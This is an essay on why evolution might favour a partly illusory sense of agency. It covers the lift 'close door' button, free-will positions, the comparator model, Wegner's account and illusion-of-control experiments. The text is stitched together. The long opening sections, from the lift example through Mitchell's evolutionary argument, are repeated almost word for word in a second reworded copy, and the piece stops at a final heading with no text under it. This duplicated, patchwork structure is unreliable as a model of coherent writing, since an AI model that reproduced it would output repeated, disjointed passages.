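# Why Evolution Might Favour a Sense of Agency That Is Partly Illusory, and What It Costs

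## What might be illusory about feeling in control?

The sense of agency is the experience of causing one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. People have it for most of their waking lives and seldom notice it. Most people also believe in free will, meaning that people choose their actions and could have chosen otherwise. Psychologists and neuroscientists have mainly studied the experience, while philosophers have argued about the belief since antiquity. Some in both groups have called the experience or the belief an illusion. If they are even partly right, natural selection has produced, or at least tolerated, a mistake that almost everyone makes. The puzzle is why it did so and what harm the mistake does.

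But a mistake about what? Even a trivial action involves several things that could be false, and they do not stand or fall together.

### One press of a button

A woman late for a meeting steps into a lift. She considers waiting, then presses the "close door" button, and the doors shut. As her finger moves, she has a feeling of agency, the low-level part of the experience, which Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, calls a "background buzz of control". If someone asks who shut the doors, she answers "I did", which is an explicit judgement of agency. She also believes that this button shuts these doors, which is a belief about her control over a particular outcome. And she thinks she could have waited instead, which is a belief in her own free will.

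Her feeling of agency would be false if her finger had not moved, or if something else had moved it. People can be wrong about whether they have moved. Bayne (2008), in *The Phenomenology of Agency*, discusses William James's example of a patient with an anaesthetised arm who tries to raise it with his eyes closed. Unknown to him, something holds the arm down, and when he looks, he is surprised that it has not risen. *A Cognitive Account of Agentive Awareness* reproduces an examination in which a patient raises only her right arm and insists that she has raised both. The woman in the lift did press the button, so her feeling of pressing it is accurate even if the button is not connected to anything.

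That verdict depends on the feeling having a modest content, roughly "I am doing this". Some theorists hold that people also experience their intentions as causing their movements, but Bayne reports that others look for such an experience in themselves and cannot find it. The disagreement matters because the psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that unconscious processes produce both the conscious intention and the act, so the intention does not cause the act. If Wegner is right, a feeling that includes "my intention moved my finger" is false every time someone presses a button, but his argument does not count against a feeling that includes only "I am doing this".

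The judgement of agency is false when someone or something else was responsible, for example if another passenger reached a second panel first or the doors were on a timer. Because the judgement draws on beliefs and context, it can differ from the feeling of agency. In Moore's example, a person alone in a room does something and an unexpected event follows. The mismatch counts against a feeling of agency, but the person concludes "that must have been me" because nobody else was there. Other people can also judge agency. Patrick Haggard's 2026 entry on the sense of agency in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats a court's verdict as a third-person judgement of agency, which may contradict what the defendant reports.

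When a button does nothing, the belief about the outcome is false, and so is "I shut the doors", but "I pressed the button" is still true. Moore lists "close door" buttons among the "placebo buttons" of daily life, though the facts about real lifts are more complicated. CBS News' *'Door Close' Buttons On Most Elevators Don't Actually Work* reports that Karen Penafiel, who heads the American lift industry's trade association, confirmed that working buttons had been phased out since a 1990 disability law. Yet she told Finney (2018), in *Does the elevator "close door" button really work?*, that the button works once a required waiting time has passed. Mental Floss' *Do 'Close Door' Buttons in Elevators Actually Do Anything?* reports that the British trade body also says the buttons work where lifts have them, after a delay that varies. So a passenger's most likely mistake is to believe that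 an early press closed doors that would have closed anyway, which is very hard to detect from inside the lift.

Psychologists call an overestimate of one's influence over an outcome an illusion of control. In the 1960s, the sociologist James Henslin observed this among St. Louis cab drivers, who threw dice harder when they needed high numbers and more gently when they needed low ones. The drivers correctly felt that they were throwing the dice, and were wrong only in thinking that the force of the throw influenced the number.

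Bayne distinguishes two ways in which an experience of agency can mislead. In superficial error, the mechanism that produces the experience misfires, as it did in James's patient. In deep error, the mechanism misleads even when it works normally in normal surroundings, as some philosophers think colour vision does. Deep error would need an evolutionary explanation, whereas superficial error needs little, since no biological sensor is perfect. The main candidate for deep error is the sense that one could have chosen otherwise.

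### Libertarians, compatibilists and sceptics

Determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix every event, including choices, raises doubt about whether the woman could really have waited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002, revised 2022) sets out the best-known argument that determinism would rule out free will, the Consequence Argument of Carl Ginet and Peter van Inwagen. On this argument, if determinism is true, her press follows from the laws of nature and events long before her birth. Neither the laws nor those events are up to her, so the press is not up to her either.

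Libertarians (the word has nothing to do with politics here) accept the argument but hold that people have free will, so they conclude that determinism is false. On their view, the woman pressed freely only if she could have waited given exactly the same past and laws of nature. Some libertarians say that her reasons caused the choice without guaranteeing it. The philosopher Derk Pereboom objects that if her reasons made pressing only about 50 per cent likely, then nothing settled whether she would press, which looks more like luck than control. Other libertarians reply that she herself settled it, as a cause in addition to the events inside her. If libertarians are right, her belief in free will is not an illusion. If nature turned out to be deterministic, or if chance entered at the wrong points between deliberation and action, they would have to conclude that no one has ever made a free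 choice. Physics does not currently establish whether nature is deterministic, because quantum mechanics has both deterministic and indeterministic interpretations.

Compatibilists think that free will can exist even if determinism is true. An older version of this view says that the woman could have waited, provided that she would have waited if she had chosen to. An agoraphobic man who is incapable of choosing to go outside passes this test, because he would go outside *if* he chose to, but he is plainly not free to go. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask instead whether the process behind the action responds to reasons. The woman would have held the doors if she had seen a colleague running towards the lift with a heavy box. The agoraphobic man's fear would keep him indoors whatever reasons he had to leave. On this account, people are right to believe that they make most ordinary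 choices freely, but wrong to believe this about phobias and compulsions. The only general illusion is a further belief that people may hold, that nothing beforehand settled what they would choose. Manipulation cases are the weak point of this account. Alfred Mele imagines a goddess who designs an embryo so that, thirty years later, the resulting man will commit a murder for reasons of his own. The man satisfies the compatibilist's conditions, but many people still judge that he is not responsible.

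Sceptics hold that nobody has free will, at least of the kind that would make people truly deserve praise or blame. Galen Strawson's argument for this does not depend on determinism. The woman acts as she does because of how she is, mentally. To be ultimately responsible for the act, she would have to be responsible for being that way. She would therefore have to have chosen to be that way for reasons, and to have chosen to be moved by those reasons, and so on without end. Strawson counts this ultimate authorship as illusory, but a sceptic can agree that the woman moved her own finger and that her deliberation made a difference. Strawson (2011), in *Free will*, adds that the experience of choice gives many people a conviction of absolute responsibility that philosophical arguments do not change. The evolutionary question is most pressing here, since the supposed error persists even in people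 who know the case against it.

Scepticism about free will is a minority view among philosophers. In the 2020 survey reported on PhilPapers' *Free will* page, 59 per cent of 1,758 respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19 per cent towards libertarianism and 11 per cent towards there being no free will. These figures don't show who is right, but anyone who asks why evolution gave us *the illusion of free will* is assuming the sceptical view from the start.

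It is also unclear how much of this is in the experience itself. To feel that her choice was free in the libertarian sense, the woman would have to experience it as something that no prior physical fact determined. Bayne doubts that an experiential system can represent such a sweeping negative. Perhaps the feeling includes nothing about the causes of a choice, and people later take this to mean that there were none. Any error would then be in their belief in free will, not in the feeling of agency.

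*Free Will Is Only an Illusion if You Are, Too*, a Scientific American article by researchers who study volition, describes a smaller error. In a 2019 experiment, Uri Maoz, Liad Mudrik and colleagues had people choose between two charities by pressing a left or right button. Sometimes the choice decided which charity received $1,000, and sometimes both were to receive $500 regardless. The readiness potential, a build-up of brain activity that often precedes spontaneous movement, appeared before the meaningless choices but not before the meaningful ones. Yet when a survey asked more than 600 people how free various choices were, they did not distinguish the arbitrary ones from the rest. The evidence is thin, because neuroscientists still disagree about what the readiness potential signifies, and its absence is at least as hard to interpret as its presence. But it suggests that a partly false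 belief in control might be accurate enough for decisions about jobs and marriages, yet wrongly extended to choices about socks and lift buttons.

### The case that evolution made real agents

There may be little illusion to explain. In *Can evolution explain free will?*, the neuroscientist Mitchell (2023) argues that natural selection produced creatures that really do act for reasons. In Mitchell's account, quantum indeterminacy and the finite amount of information in the universe at any moment mean that the state of the particles and the laws of physics do not fix what happens next. The way a system is organised can therefore affect what it does, by constraining its parts without breaking any law. Living things are organised in ways that keep them going, and selection preserves the forms of organisation that do this well. Organisms that move about in search of better conditions need sensors,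 muscles and some means of control. Nervous systems added learning and prediction, and humans can also examine their own beliefs and desires and change their minds. Our actions still have prior causes, and Mitchell thinks this influence of the past is what allows a self to persist.

On this view, the woman in the lift feels in charge because she is in charge in the sense that matters. The biological steps seem to me much better supported than the physical one, which Mitchell presents in passing as "a viable interpretation".

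## What might be illusory about feeling in control?

The sense of agency is the experience of causing one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. People have it for most of their waking lives but seldom notice it. Most people also believe in free will, meaning that people choose their actions and could have chosen otherwise. Psychologists and neuroscientists have mainly studied the experience, while philosophers have argued about the belief since antiquity, and writers in both groups have called the experience or the belief an illusion. If they are even partly right, natural selection has produced, or at least not eliminated, a mistake that almost everyone makes, which raises the questions of why this happened and what disadvantages the mistake has.

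But a mistake about what? Even a trivial action involves several things that could be false, and they do not stand or fall together.

### One press of a button

A woman late for a meeting steps into a lift. She considers waiting, then presses the "close door" button, and the doors slide shut. As her finger moves, she has a feeling of agency. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) calls this low-level part of the experience a "background buzz of control". If someone asks who shut the doors, she answers "I did", which is an explicit judgement of agency. She also believes that this button shuts these doors, which is a belief about her control over one particular outcome. And she thinks she could have waited instead, which is a belief in her own free will.

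Her feeling of agency would be false if her finger had not moved, or if something else had moved it. Bayne (2008), in *The Phenomenology of Agency*, discusses William James's example of a patient with an anaesthetised arm who tries to raise it with his eyes closed. Something holds the arm down without his knowledge, and when he opens his eyes he is surprised that it has not risen. *A Cognitive Account of Agentive Awareness* reproduces an examination in which a patient raises only her right arm and insists that she has raised both. The woman in the lift did press the button, so her feeling of pressing it is accurate whether or not the button is connected to anything.

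That verdict assumes that the content of the feeling is roughly "I am doing this". Some theorists hold that people also experience their intentions as causing their movements, while others, as Bayne reports, look for such an experience in themselves and cannot find it. The disagreement matters because the psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that unconscious processes produce both the conscious intention and the act, so the intention does not cause the act. If Wegner is right and the feeling includes "my intention moved my finger", then it is false every time someone presses a button. His argument does not show that the feeling is false if it includes only "I am doing this".

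The judgement of agency is false when someone or something else was responsible, for example if another passenger reached a second panel first or the doors were on a timer. Because this judgement draws on beliefs and context, it can differ from the feeling of agency. In Moore's example, a person alone in a room acts, and something unexpected happens. The mismatch weakens the feeling of agency, but the person still concludes "that must have been me" because nobody else was there. Other people can also make this judgement. Patrick Haggard, in the 2026 entry on the sense of agency in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, treats a court's verdict as a third-person judgement of agency, which may contradict the defendant's account.

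When a lift's "close door" button is dead, the passenger's belief about the outcome is false, and so is "I shut the doors", but "I pressed the button" is still true. Moore lists these buttons among the "placebo buttons" of daily life, though the facts about real lifts are less clear-cut. CBS News' *'Door Close' Buttons On Most Elevators Don't Actually Work* reports that Karen Penafiel, the head of the American lift industry's trade association, confirmed that working buttons had gradually disappeared after a 1990 disability law. Yet Finney's *Does the elevator "close door" button really work?* (2018) quotes Penafiel as denying that the button is merely a placebo, because it works once a compulsory waiting time has passed. Mental Floss' *Do 'Close Door' Buttons in Elevators Actually Do Anything?* reports that the British trade body also says the buttons work where lifts have them, after a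 delay that varies. So a passenger's most likely mistake is to credit an early press with a closing that would have happened anyway, which is very hard to detect from inside the lift.

In psychology, an illusion of control is an overestimate of one's influence over an outcome. Moore recounts a case from the 1960s, when the sociologist Henslin watched St. Louis cab drivers throw dice harder when they needed high numbers and more gently when they needed low ones. The drivers correctly felt that they were throwing the dice, and their only mistake was believing that the force of a throw could influence the number rolled.

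Bayne distinguishes two ways an experience of agency can mislead. In superficial error, the mechanism that produces the experience misfires, as with James's patient. In deep error, the mechanism misleads even when it works normally in normal surroundings, as some philosophers think colour vision does. Superficial error needs little evolutionary explanation, since no biological sensor is perfect, but deep error would need explaining. The main candidate for deep error is the sense that one could have chosen otherwise.

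### Libertarians, compatibilists and sceptics

Determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix every event, including choices, raises doubt about whether the woman could have waited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002, revised 2022) sets out the best-known argument that determinism would rule out free will, the Consequence Argument of Carl Ginet and Peter van Inwagen. If determinism is true, her press follows from the laws of nature and events long before her birth. Neither those events nor the laws are up to her, so what follows from them, including the press, is not up to her either.

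Libertarians (in the non-political sense) accept the argument but believe that people have free will, so they conclude that determinism is false. For the woman to be free, it must have been possible for her to wait, given the whole past and all the laws of nature. Some libertarians say that her reasons caused the choice without guaranteeing it. The philosopher Derk Pereboom objects that if her reasons made pressing only about 50 per cent likely, nothing settled whether she would press, which looks more like luck than control. Other libertarians reply that she herself settled it, as a cause in addition to the events inside her. If libertarians are right about the world, her belief in free will is true and there is no illusion. If nature turned out to be deterministic, or if chance entered at the wrong points between deliberation and action, they would have to say the belief is false for every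 choice anyone has made. Physics does not currently settle whether nature is deterministic, because quantum mechanics has both deterministic and indeterministic interpretations.

Compatibilists think that free will can exist even if determinism is true. On an older version of the view, the woman could have waited if she would have waited had she chosen to. This test is too weak, because an agoraphobic man who cannot choose to go outside also passes it. He would go outside if he chose to, but he is not free to go. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask instead whether the process behind the action responds to reasons. The woman would have held the doors if she had seen a colleague running towards the lift with a heavy box, whereas the agoraphobic man's fear would keep him indoors whatever reasons he had to leave. On this account, belief in free will is true of most ordinary choices but false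 of phobias and compulsions. The only general illusion is the further belief, which people may hold, that nothing beforehand settled what they would choose. The account is weakest on manipulation. Alfred Mele imagines a goddess who designs an embryo so that, thirty years later, the man it becomes will commit a murder for reasons of his own. He satisfies the compatibilist's conditions, but many people still judge that he is not responsible.

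Sceptics hold that nobody has the kind of free will that would make people truly deserve praise or blame. Galen Strawson's argument for this does not depend on determinism. The woman acts as she does because of how she is, mentally. To be ultimately responsible for the act, she would have to be responsible for being that way. She would therefore have to have chosen to be that way for reasons, and to have chosen to be moved by those reasons, and so on without end. Strawson counts this ultimate authorship as illusory, but a sceptic can agree that the woman moved her own finger and that her deliberation made a difference. Strawson (2011), in *Free will*, adds that the experience of choice gives many people a conviction of absolute responsibility that philosophical arguments do not affect. The evolutionary question is most pressing here, since the supposed error survives in people who know the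 case against it.

Scepticism about free will is a minority view among philosophers. In the 2020 survey on PhilPapers' *Free will* page, 59 per cent of 1,758 respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19 per cent towards libertarianism and 11 per cent towards there being no free will. The survey doesn't show which view is right, but asking why evolution gave us *the illusion of free will* assumes the view that 11 per cent favoured.

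It is also unclear how much of this is in the experience itself. To feel that her choice was free in the libertarian sense, the woman would have to experience it as not determined by any prior physical fact. Bayne is unsure that an experiential system can represent such a broad negative. Perhaps the feeling doesn't represent the causes of a choice at all, and any error comes later, when people infer that there were none. In that case the feeling of agency would be accurate even if the belief in free will were mistaken.

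*Free Will Is Only an Illusion if You Are, Too*, a Scientific American article by researchers who study volition, describes a smaller error. In a 2019 experiment, Uri Maoz, Liad Mudrik and colleagues had people choose between two non-profit organisations by pressing a left or right button. Sometimes the choice decided which one received $1,000, and sometimes both were to receive $500 regardless. The readiness potential, a build-up of brain activity that precedes simple spontaneous movements, appeared before the meaningless choices but not before the meaningful ones. Yet when a later survey asked more than 600 people how free various choices seemed, their ratings did not reflect this difference. The evidence is thin, because neuroscientists are still uncertain what either the presence or the absence of the readiness potential signifies. But it suggests that a belief in control might be sound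 enough for decisions about jobs and marriages and still be partly false, because people also apply it to trivial choices such as which socks to wear or which lift button to press.

### The case that evolution made real agents

There may be little illusion to explain. In *Can evolution explain free will?*, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell (2023) argues that natural selection produced creatures that really do act for reasons. On his account, quantum indeterminacy and the finite amount of information in the universe at any moment mean that the state of the particles and the laws of physics do not fix what happens next. A system's organisation can therefore affect what it does by constraining its parts, without breaking any physical law. Living things are organised in ways that keep them going, and selection preserves the versions that do this well. Moving about in search of better conditions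 takes sensors, muscles and some means of control. Nervous systems added learning and prediction, and humans can also examine their own beliefs and desires and change their minds. Our actions still have prior causes, and Mitchell thinks this influence of the past is what allows a self to persist.

On this view, the woman in the lift feels in control because she is, in the sense that matters. The biological steps in the argument are much firmer than the physical one, which Mitchell calls only "a viable interpretation". He needs the physical step because he argues that in a deterministic universe things would happen, but nobody would do anything. A compatibilist would accept the biological steps without the physical one.

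Natural selection may not favour truly open choices over choices that are merely hard to predict. Hills (2019) points out in *Neurocognitive free will* that animals gain from being unpredictable when they explore or face an opponent, but that the source of the unpredictability may not matter. Unless the opponent can compute every deterministic future, ordinary noise in the nervous system works as well as quantum chance. Animals with either kind of choice would then leave equally many descendants. So selection can explain why people choose flexibly and feel that they do, but it could hardly have shaped their beliefs about whether those choices are undetermined. Mitchell's case also defends the sense of control much better than it defends ultimate responsibility, because Strawson could accept all of it and still reply that nobody chose to be the agent that evolution and upbringing made.

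### Traits and their costs

Explaining why any false part of the feeling of control evolved requires three terms from evolutionary biology. Fitness is an organism's expected success in leaving descendants, relative to others in its population. A bird that hatches more chicks than it can feed may raise fewer than a neighbour with a smaller clutch, and so have lower fitness. An adaptation is a trait that selection spread or maintained because it raised fitness. In one of Hills's examples, cockroaches flee in a direction picked at random from a set of escape directions, so predators can't learn where to strike. A by-product is a trait that exists because it comes with a selected trait, not for any benefit of its own. Blood is red because haemoglobin is red, and haemoglobin spread because it carries oxygen.

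A heuristic is a simple rule or representation that saves effort and works well enough in its usual setting. For example, many animals search close to where they last found food and range more widely when they stop finding it. This rule requires no map and works because food tends to come in clumps, but it wastes time where food is scattered evenly. A heuristic can itself be an adaptation, and different parts of the sense of agency can fall into different categories. The feeling of agency might be an adaptation, while the belief in undetermined choice is a by-product of that feeling. A stronger claim is that the belief is an adaptive misbelief, a false belief that selection favoured because holding it raised fitness.

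A representation takes energy, time and attention to produce and keep, and acting on it where it is wrong causes losses. Reducing those losses can require more resources because, as Hills notes, brains trade the accuracy of their computations against the metabolic energy used to process information. A more accurate picture of oneself may therefore take more energy to maintain.

Neither cost means much unless it is compared with that of an alternative. Let *R* and *E* be the running and error costs of the representation people actually have, and *R′* and *E′* those of an alternative. The existing representation is costly, in the sense that matters to selection, only if *R* + *E* is greater than *R′* + *E′*. The alternative must also be feasible, meaning that a brain could run it and evolution could have reached it, which rules out flawless self-knowledge at no cost.

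Suppose, for illustration, that pressing "close door" takes half a second and that a working button saves four seconds. Pressing wastes half a second if the button is dead and saves a net three and a half seconds if it works. Always pressing therefore saves time overall as long as more than one button in eight works. A passenger who traced the wiring before deciding would make no errors, but would spend more time checking than the button could save.

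The alternatives to a belief in free will are harder to list than those for lift buttons. They might include a belief in determinism, a careful compatibilist belief, or no opinion at all, which is presumably the case for every other animal. The same belief could seem to have minor disadvantages compared with one of these and serious disadvantages compared with another.

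## How does the brain produce the sense of agency, and how accurate is it?

Pressing a lift button reliably produces a feeling of agency, but some people lose this feeling. Patients with anarchic hand syndrome, which follows damage to the middle of the frontal lobes, move a hand in response to nearby objects and experience the movement as involuntary. Some people with psychosis feel that an outside force causes their actions, and a few feel that they control events they have no influence on. The brain therefore has to work out which events the person caused, and it can miss some that they did cause or include some that they didn't. The best-known account of how it works this out is the comparator model.

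### Predicting the result of a movement

The idea behind the model comes from the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz. When the eyes move, the image of a room sweeps across the retina, yet the room seems to stay still. Helmholtz argued that the brain uses its command to the eye muscles to predict how the image will shift, and subtracts that shift before the person becomes aware of it.

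The comparator model extends this to agency. Suppose someone uses a mouse to move a cursor to the right.

1. Motor areas of the cortex send a command to the muscles of the arm.
2. They also send a copy of the command, called an efference copy, to an internal model, which is the brain's learned representation of how the arm responds to commands.
3. From the copy, the internal model generates a prediction of the arm's path and of the cursor's movement.
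4. Signals arrive from the eyes, skin and joints about what actually happened.
5. The brain subtracts the observed result from the predicted one. If the difference is close to zero, the person feels that they moved the cursor. A large difference, or prediction error, weakens the feeling.

None of these steps concerns what caused the command. A brain could run the same comparison and get the same result in a deterministic or an indeterministic universe. So the comparator could be perfectly accurate about who moved the cursor and still provide no evidence about whether that person could have chosen otherwise.

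Haggard describes two weaknesses of the model in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. First, when prediction and outcome match perfectly, the signal is zero, and it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience. People who cook a soufflé still taste and enjoy it, although they predicted the taste. Second, people sometimes work out what they did only afterwards.

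The evidence for this second point comes from an indirect measure of the feeling of agency. It is strange to ask people whether they pressed a key they have just pressed, so researchers often study the perceived timing of events instead. Participants watch a rotating clock hand and press a key, and a tone follows 250 milliseconds later. They judge where the hand was when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. They place the press slightly too late and the tone slightly too early, so the two seem closer together than they were. This effect, called intentional binding, disappears when something else moves the finger. A weaker version occurs when people watch someone else act, so the effect is not a pure measure of agency.

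In 2008, James Moore and Haggard varied how often the tone followed the press. When it usually followed, participants judged the press to be later than it was even on trials with no tone, so expecting a tone was enough to shift their judgement. When it followed less often, they judged the press to be later only on trials where the tone came. Prediction cannot explain this second result, because the shift depended on a tone that came after the press. The brain must have used the tone to revise its estimate of when the press happened.

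### Weighing other cues

Many researchers think the brain combines several cues to agency, including the comparator's output, roughly as statisticians combine noisy estimates of one quantity, by weighting each in proportion to its reliability. In the standard statistical rule, if cue *i* gives the estimate *xᵢ* with variance *σᵢ²*, the combined estimate is Σ*wᵢxᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = (1/*σᵢ²*) / Σ(1/*σⱼ²*). A cue with a variance of 1 therefore gets four times the weight of a cue with a variance of 4.

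The sense of agency also depends on how easy it is to choose an action. Sidarus, Vuorre and colleagues (2017), in *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency*, had 23 students play a computer game in which they moved a cursor to catch some falling letters and avoid others. After each 30-second game, the students rated how much control they felt. In some games, visual noise made the letters harder to identify but left the cursor clear, so it was harder to choose a movement but no harder to see its result. This lowered ratings by about 6 points out of 100. In other games, the cursor did not follow the mouse accurately, and ratings fell by about 50 points. The noise lowered ratings more when the cursor worked properly (about 9 points) than when it did not (under 3).

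The students evidently relied much more on whether the cursor obeyed them than on how easy it was to choose. But the faulty cursor also hurt their performance far more than the noise did, so the size of the gap means less than it seems to. The noise still had an effect after the researchers allowed for how well the students thought they had done, so playing badly doesn't fully explain it. In an earlier version of the game, some letters vanished without being caught, and players felt less in control even though they knew their scores had improved.

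Prior beliefs also affect the sense of agency, and expecting to have control may sometimes weaken it. In *Control over self and others' face*, Wen, Mei and colleagues (2024) used an image-generating system to let 20 people steer a face on a screen, either their own or the experimenter's, by moving their own face. People felt less control over their own face, even though it followed their movements slightly more accurately. Wen and colleagues suggest that people who expect full control watch for errors, so even a small lag greatly weakens their sense of control, whereas people who don't expect control look for any sign of a response. Participants did move more, and in more varied ways, when steering the experimenter's face. But people may also know their own face better and so spot faults in it more easily. Either way, a prior belief can change how much other cues count, as well as being a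 cue itself.

Context mainly affects the judgement of agency. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, asked people to give a computer an instruction, which it then carried out. Intentional binding suggested that people felt agency over the computer's first action but not over the final outcome. Yet they judged that they had caused the outcome if it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific. They had no efference copy for what the computer did, but they could reason that it would not have happened without them.

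### Wegner's rival account

Daniel Wegner thought that this kind of reasoning produced the experience of will. He and Thalia Wheatley proposed that people infer that they willed an action when a thought about it comes shortly before it, fits it, and there is no other obvious cause. People infer that one billiard ball moved another in much the same way. On this account, the feeling of willing an action is a conclusion about the action and plays no part in producing it.

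The two accounts make different predictions about someone who does not move. Without a motor command there is no efference copy and nothing to compare, so the comparator model predicts no feeling of agency. Wegner's theory predicts that a well-timed thought could be enough to produce one. Didion and colleagues describe how Wegner's team tested this. A participant in a smock kept their arms at their sides while an experimenter behind them reached forward through the sleeves. Participants reported some control over the experimenter's arms, particularly if they heard instructions for each movement in advance.

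This supports Wegner, at least for what people say about their agency. But intentional binding disappears in passive movements, which fits the comparator model better, since the finger moves and the tone sounds but the brain sends no command. Wegner could reply that those trials also lack a prior intention. Moore and Haggard's results suggest that the brain both predicts and infers, and relies more on inference when prediction is poor.

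Wegner also held that people cannot observe the real causes of their choices. *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions* describes an experiment that used a magician's forcing technique to steer people towards one of four cards. The technique worked on 55 per cent of them, and an average of 15 per cent chose each of the other cards. People who picked the target card estimated that 40 per cent of others would pick it too, which was about the same as the estimate other participants gave for their own cards. Those who had picked the most popular card seemed to have little idea that their choice was more common.

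But a feeling that depends on inference may still be accurate, just as a doctor who infers an infection from a fever is often right. Fooling the feeling in an experiment doesn't show that it is wrong in ordinary life. Wegner's team had to hide an experimenter behind a smock because the arms that emerge from a person's sleeves ordinarily belong to that person. Similarly, a thought of reaching that comes just before an arm reaches almost always comes from the brain that moves the arm, so "I did that" is usually true even if the thought did not cause the movement.

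### Lights that nobody controls

The more common worry is about outcomes. In 1979, the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students to judge how much control they had over a green light. On each trial, a student chose whether to press a button, and the light then came on or stayed off. The true degree of control is the difference that pressing makes to the chance of the light:

Δ*P* = *P*(light | press) − *P*(light | no press)

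Suppose a student presses on 20 of 40 trials and the light comes on after 15 of those presses. If it also comes on in 15 of the 20 trials without a press, Δ*P* is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. Pressing makes no difference, though the student has seen 15 apparent successes.

Alloy and Abramson found that non-depressed students overestimated their control over a light when it came on often or when they wanted it to come on. Depressed students were much more accurate. This result became known as depressive realism. It has influenced evolutionary arguments because it suggests that an inflated sense of control is part of good mental health, and that people suffer from judging their control accurately.

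Later work supports the illusion of control but not the difference between depressed and non-depressed people. *Testing for Depressive Realism in a Clinically Depressed Sample* (Venkatesh, Moulds and Mitchell, 2018) reports an experiment in which 28 clinically depressed and 39 non-depressed people completed 40 trials with a light that came on 30 times whatever they did. Among those who pressed on roughly half the trials, as instructed, average ratings of control in the different conditions ranged from 26 to 44 out of 100. The depressed participants were not significantly more accurate. The sample was too small to rule out a real difference, but the paper also cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Michael Moore and David Fresco, in which depressed people overestimated their control almost as much as others did (by 0.53 standard deviations, against 0.60).

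In *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), Dev, Moore and colleagues ran a larger, preregistered test, in which 246 online workers and 134 students did a 40-round version of the task. According to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, participants had either no control over a light that came on a quarter of the time, no control over one that came on three-quarters of the time, or partial control. Dev and colleagues found no evidence that people with more depressive symptoms judged their control more accurately or were less overconfident on an intelligence test. If anything, the more depressed online workers overestimated their control more, which the researchers think may have been due to anxiety.

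The original finding may also have a more mundane explanation. Depressed people may press the button less often, and so see fewer lights that happen to follow a press. If so, they would have been more accurate because they had different evidence, not because they had greater insight into themselves.

### Choices that seem earlier than they were

People can also be wrong about when they chose. In *A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice*, Adam Bear and Paul Bloom (2016) showed people five white circles and asked them to pick one mentally before one turned red. A randomly selected circle turned red after 50 to 1,000 milliseconds. Participants then said whether they had picked that circle, picked another, or run out of time. Those who had finished choosing in time should have picked the red circle 20 per cent of the time. In Scientific American's *What Neuroscience Says about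 Free Will*, Bear reports that the rate participants claimed was above 30 per cent when the circle turned red very quickly and fell to around 20 per cent at long delays. If participants had just been lying or boasting, the delay should not have mattered. The bias also appeared in a second experiment with only two options, even when people were highly confident about their choice.

If the red circle determined a proportion *q* of the choices and the rest were independent of it, people would report picking red at a rate of *q* + 0.2(1 − *q*). A rate of 30 per cent gives *q* = 0.125, or one choice in eight. So most of the reports could be accurate even under the conditions that produce the illusion.

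Bear and Bloom considered the possibility that the mind reorders events, so that a choice made after the colour change seems to have come before it. *The postdictive effect of choice reflects the modulation of attention on choice* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) tested a simpler explanation, that the sudden colour attracts attention and influences a choice still in progress. When 25 students saw two circles change colour at once, so that neither stood out, the effect vanished. In a second experiment, a brief visual cue appeared beside one of the circles, and the effect returned only when that circle was the red one.

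On this explanation, participants did choose a circle, but they wrongly thought they had finished choosing before the colour changed, and they didn't notice what had influenced them. This is an error about agency, but it occurs only at delays of about a quarter of a second or less, so it has little bearing on decisions that take a minute or more.

### Mistaking coincidence for control

Someone who claims control they don't have may be ignoring the evidence or responding to evidence that happens to be misleading. Yon, Bunce and Press (2020), in *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, designed an experiment to tell these apart. Their 48 participants made circular hand movements, without seeing their hands, while a dot circled on a screen. The dot followed the hand on half of the 300 trials and replayed a movement from an earlier trial on the other half. Participants said they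 were in control on 88 per cent of the trials where they were and 36 per cent of the trials where they were not.

People were more likely to falsely claim control of a replay the more closely it happened to resemble what their hand was doing. Yon and colleagues compared models of a "sensitive" agent, which responds only to this resemblance, and a "grandiose" agent, which also starts out inclined to answer "yes". The sensitive model accounted for 66.5 per cent of the variation between people in the strength of the illusion, and adding grandiosity raised this only to 66.9 per cent.

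This shows why some people had stronger illusions than others, but not why the average illusion was as strong as it was. In a separate simulation based only on sensitivity to resemblance, the bias was about a third of its real size (−0.22 against −0.71 on the researchers' scale, where lower numbers mean more claims of control). The result shows only that illusions of control *can* arise without grandiosity, which is how Yon and colleagues present it. It also doesn't cover overconfidence before people have seen any outcomes, as in Ellen Langer's 1975 studies of games of chance. Those famous findings may not be robust, though. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), questions them and points to four replication attempts from 1995.

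How much a false-alarm rate of 36 per cent matters depends on how often people really are in control. In the experiment they were in control half the time, so about 71 per cent of their claims of control were correct. If in daily life a person were in control of 95 per cent of the movements that look like their own, the same hit and false-alarm rates would make 98 per cent of their claims correct. Only about 22 per cent of their denials would be correct, because missed cases of control would outnumber the few real cases of no control. Under those conditions, it would be good judgement to lean towards claiming control.

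In *When is a causal illusion an illusion?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2024), 371 students clicked on a circle and then gained points, lost points or saw no change. Half of these outcomes depended on a click and half happened regardless. By the second half of the session, students could tell whether they had caused the outcome about 80 per cent of the time. In an earlier experiment, pigeons were about as accurate at telling whether their pecks had turned on a light, so the ability does not require any belief about agency. But the students were biased towards saying they had caused the outcome, especially after gaining points. This bias was stronger in the more accurate half of the students, which is hard to explain if it comes from confusion.

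Yon and colleagues suggest that people might be paying more attention to coincidences between their actions and good outcomes, rather than taking credit for good news. Gomes-Ng and colleagues could not test this because their data did not let them analyse how closely each click had preceded the event. Their result is still the best evidence here for a bias that goes beyond honest error, because participants lost as many points for a wrong "I did it" as for a wrong "I didn't".

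### Why an unbiased judge overestimates zero control

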